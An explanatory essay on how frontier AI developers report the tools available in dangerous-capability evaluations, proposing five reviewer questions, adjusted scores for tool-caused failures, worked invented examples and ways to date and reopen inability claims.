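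Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (November 2025) considers how much cheaper the model could make cyberattacks "if integrated into an AI system". This wording implies tools but doesn't identify any. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google often mentioned a test of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the result, and found several cases of the same omission in Anthropic's much longer document. Sometimes the disclosed environment is close to a plain command line such as Bash. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives "Bash and Python execution" as an example of what one developer disclosed about its cyber tests.

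Press summaries are a poor basis for judging an evaluation's tools. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts but never completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system. Before concluding that the model can't attack industrial systems, a reviewer would have to check in the institute's own report whether the agent had software for working with industrial controllers.

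### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. To meet its minimum requirements, developers must state whether the model had any tools and, for tests of agents, describe the tools and computing environment in general terms. Full credit requires much more detail, including the limits on time or text.

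Developers must also report the results of any runs with major changes to the setup, such as different access to tools, or state that there were none. Another criterion is that they specify what result would prove their conclusion wrong.

A developer could probably meet STREAM's minimum on tools by writing that the agent had a Linux shell and web search. The criterion doesn't cover tools the evaluators considered and left out. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM assesses the reporting rather than the evaluation, so a developer could get full marks for an excellent description of an inadequate harness. The standard doesn't yet cover cyber tests, though McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it would be fairly simple.

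If a report lacks these details, a low score is not enough to show that the model lacks the ability. The evaluators may have failed to bring it out, or safeguards may have suppressed it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None included full details of elicitation or a description of a concrete result that would prove its conclusions wrong.

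An evaluation's setup can hide a difference between models. When OpenAI used an easier answer format for the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's developer, SecureBio, used its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A missing tool could hide an improvement in the same way if neither model can get past the point where it needs the tool.

Disclosure has improved in places since then. In one test in the Astra card, the model has to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. OpenAI lists the tools the model had in enough detail for a biologist to see which ones were missing: Python, standard sequence-analysis tools, and models from the ESM, Evo and Boltz families.

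Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. For tools, the body could confirm that the model had a working decompiler without saying which one.

### Five questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can work through these questions in order:

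1. Did the model have the function it needed, in any form?
2. Did its failures result from the lack of that function?
3. Could the actor in the threat model have got a ready-made substitute at the time?
4. Did the evaluators try that substitute?
5. How far below the threshold was the result?

A function here is something a tool does, such as decompiling a program or looking up a protein. Ghidra, a Ghidra server and IDA Pro can all decompile programs, so any of them would satisfy a first check. Because an installed program can still fail, the reviewer should also look for evidence that the function worked, such as an excerpt showing the model using it successfully.

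To find out why the model failed, the reviewer needs a count of failures by cause. If the report doesn't include one, the reviewer should ask the developer for it.

OpenAI deals with refusals in a way that suggests how to use such a count. Astra refuses some biology questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that treats refusals as correct answers. On one set of 60 questions, this raised the result from 63% to 90%, above the indicative threshold of 80%. A reviewer can do the same with failures caused by a missing tool. If the model solved *k* of *n* tasks, and the lack of the tool caused *f* of the failures, the adjusted score is

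(*k* + *f*) / *n*.

In the earlier decompiler example, the adjusted score is (2 + 14) / 20 = 80%, while the model scored 65% with the server. The adjustment is deliberately generous, but like any estimate from logs, it can still be too low.

The kind of failure matters as well as the number. Anthropic bases its claim about novel weapons partly on the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, which a database probably wouldn't improve much. But its reviewers also found scaling errors and guessed figures, and a calculator or database might prevent some of those, so it would help to know what the "research tools" were.

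Whether a substitute was available depends on the actor and the date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to specify the threat actor and attack techniques in each threat scenario. A reviewer can then check whether that actor could have afforded the tool and had the skill to use it. A test that finished in September should not be criticised for omitting a server released in November, but the new server may be a reason not to repeat the test's conclusion in December.

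If the evaluators tried the substitute, they should report the scores with and without it and the margin of error.

The last step is to compare the adjusted score, including its margin of error, with the threshold. This can be difficult even with good disclosure. In one biology test, Astra had to predict how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would package. It scored 0.528, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. The model had Python, web search and a container that ran on CPUs, so a reviewer might ask whether OpenAI had also tried the test with GPUs and a larger protein model.

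GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 on the same test. When a newer and generally stronger model does no better than its predecessor, something that affects both, such as the harness or noise in the data, may be limiting their scores. The two scores don't establish this, but they give more reason to ask the question about processors.

### Two invented reports

Suppose a reviewer receives two reports, each with an inability claim.

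The firmware report covers 50 tasks in which a model looks for security flaws in compiled router software. The developer set a threshold of 25, and the model solved 9. The model had no Ghidra server, but the machine had Ghidra and scripts for decompiling functions and searching the code. The evaluators had checked the scripts, and the model used them in every task. In 33 of the 41 failures, it decompiled the right function but didn't recognise the flaw. In the other 8, it ran out of time because Ghidra had to reload the program for each command.

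The biology report covers 40 tasks that involve analysing harmless data. In a typical task, the model receives measurements of gene activity and has to work out which biological process has changed. The model solved 18, below the threshold of 24. Its machine had Python and statistics packages but no internet connection or database. The report doesn't explain the 22 failures. When the reviewer asks, the developer finds that in 15 of them the model did the statistics correctly but was wrong about what the genes do. In the other 7, it chose the wrong analysis.

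| Question | Firmware report | Biology report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the function present? | Yes, through Ghidra and scripts | No, the model had no source of information about genes |
| How many failures resulted from its absence? | None, though slow access to Ghidra caused 8 of 41 | 15 of 22 |
| Could the actor have got a substitute? | Yes, free Ghidra servers | Yes, free databases and connectors |
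| Did the evaluators try it? | No | No |
| What was the score? | 9 of 50 (18%), with a threshold of 50% | 18 of 40 (45%), with a threshold of 60% |
| What is the adjusted score? | 17 of 50 (34%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |

The missing server matters little in the firmware report. A server that kept the program loaded might have rescued the 8 slow runs, which would have raised the score to 34%. With 50 independent tasks, the margin of error is

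1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 50) ≈ 0.13,

so even the upper end, 47%, is below the threshold.

This result applies to thin Ghidra wrappers, which are servers that mainly make Ghidra faster or easier to use. A server that supplied expert procedures might have prompted the model to check for the flaws it overlooked. If another 8 of the 33 runs had succeeded as a result, the model would have reached the threshold. The reviewer should therefore accept the claim for thin wrappers but ask whether any server that supplied expert procedures was available.

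The missing database can leave the biology report's claim unsupported. The model needed facts that it couldn't work out from the data but that anyone in the threat model could have looked up. Gao and colleagues measured gains of about 12 and 22 points on database questions. Gains of that size would raise this model's score from 45% to about 57% or 67%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. The report therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, although the reviewer can't conclude that the model has it either.

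Even if the machine had to be offline for security, the developer could have copied a database onto it before the test. OpenAI's own researchers have treated looking things up as part of a model's biological capability since at least August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the company's gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology, and trained it in an environment with web browsing.

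The developer could still make the narrower claim that the model can't reliably interpret such data from memory, but an attacker wouldn't be limited to what the model remembers.

### What a safety margin can replace

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between the measured score and the level that would count as dangerous. The developer can create this gap by setting a lower threshold that triggers an early warning. Google's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports that the model reached the company's alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not its critical level.

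A margin can make up for a missing tool if the tool's likely effect is small and fairly well understood. The firmware developer could reasonably use a margin instead of testing every thin Ghidra wrapper.

A safety margin can't make up for a missing function that the tasks require, because strong and weak models will then both score close to zero. In Yu and colleagues' chemistry test, GPT-4o named 0% of molecules correctly without tools and 70% with them. Suppose a developer had set a threshold of 50% and required models to score at least 30 points below it. GPT-4o without tools would have met that requirement easily, even though with tools it scored 20 points above the threshold.

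A developer who uses the same margin for several purposes also has to check that it is large enough for all of them together. If sampling error could account for 13 points of a 15-point margin, only 2 points are left to cover both missing tools and better prompts.

### Dating and reopening a claim

An inability claim should date its tools as well as its model. The firmware developer could write: "With the tools on our list of 1 September 2026, version 2 of the model solved 18% of the tasks. We will withdraw our claim if any tool available to a competent criminal raises this to 50%." The second sentence is the kind of falsification condition that STREAM recommends.

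The date of an evaluation's tool list matters because the list soon becomes outdated. At the rate of growth in Stein's census, a six-month-old list would include only about a fifth of the tools available, though many of the missing ones may duplicate tools already on it.

Developers already have documents they could use for such updates. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a broader risk report on a separate schedule. Its August 2026 risk report covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July. OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to the Astra card, and used it on 22 September to announce corrections to health scores affected by a misconfigured test. None of the log's six entries as of 29 September reported a retest because of a new outside tool.

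Several kinds of event should reopen a claim:

- A new server offers a function that the tested harness lacked.
- An actor in the threat model gains access to an existing tool, for example through a free version.
- Researchers or investigators publish evidence that a tool improves results on similar tasks.
- The developer changes the model, or extends the claim to another model.

Reopening a claim means going through the five questions again, which doesn't always require a new test. For another thin Ghidra wrapper, the firmware developer would only need to add a note to its records. A server that ran the router's code and automatically tested suspected flaws would add a function, so the developer should repeat the test with that server.

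Until the developer has an answer, the claim is unsupported but not necessarily false. In the meantime, the developer can treat the model as over the threshold, as OpenAI has sometimes done. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still add safeguards or restrict access. But releasing a model's weights is often irreversible, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, so a claim about an open-weight model needs a larger margin to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

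### What a review costs

In Reed and colleagues' careful review of public documents, two analysts independently assessed every relevant criterion for most evaluations and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to resolve disagreements and invited the companies to respond. A review limited to the five questions about tools should take less work. Two people could probably complete one in a week or two if the developer answered promptly.

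Testing costs more, but a limited retest can be cheap. The biology developer could copy a database onto the test machine and run each of the 40 tasks five times. At Singer and colleagues' maximum of $15 a run, the 200 runs would cost $3,000, plus staff time. By comparison, McCaslin and colleagues' invented example of good reporting has six researchers spending eight weeks on elicitation.

Some outside organisations get access to the model but may be investigating something other than the evaluation's tools. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, along with its scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR was studying whether the model could automate AI research, and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic includes METR's findings in the system card, but they are not evidence that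 anyone outside the company checked the tools in its cyber or biological tests.

The time and effort a review takes also depend on the developer's records. A developer that kept the transcripts and a list of installed packages can probably answer a reviewer's questions in a few days. Without the transcripts, the developer would have to repeat the test to find out why the model failed.
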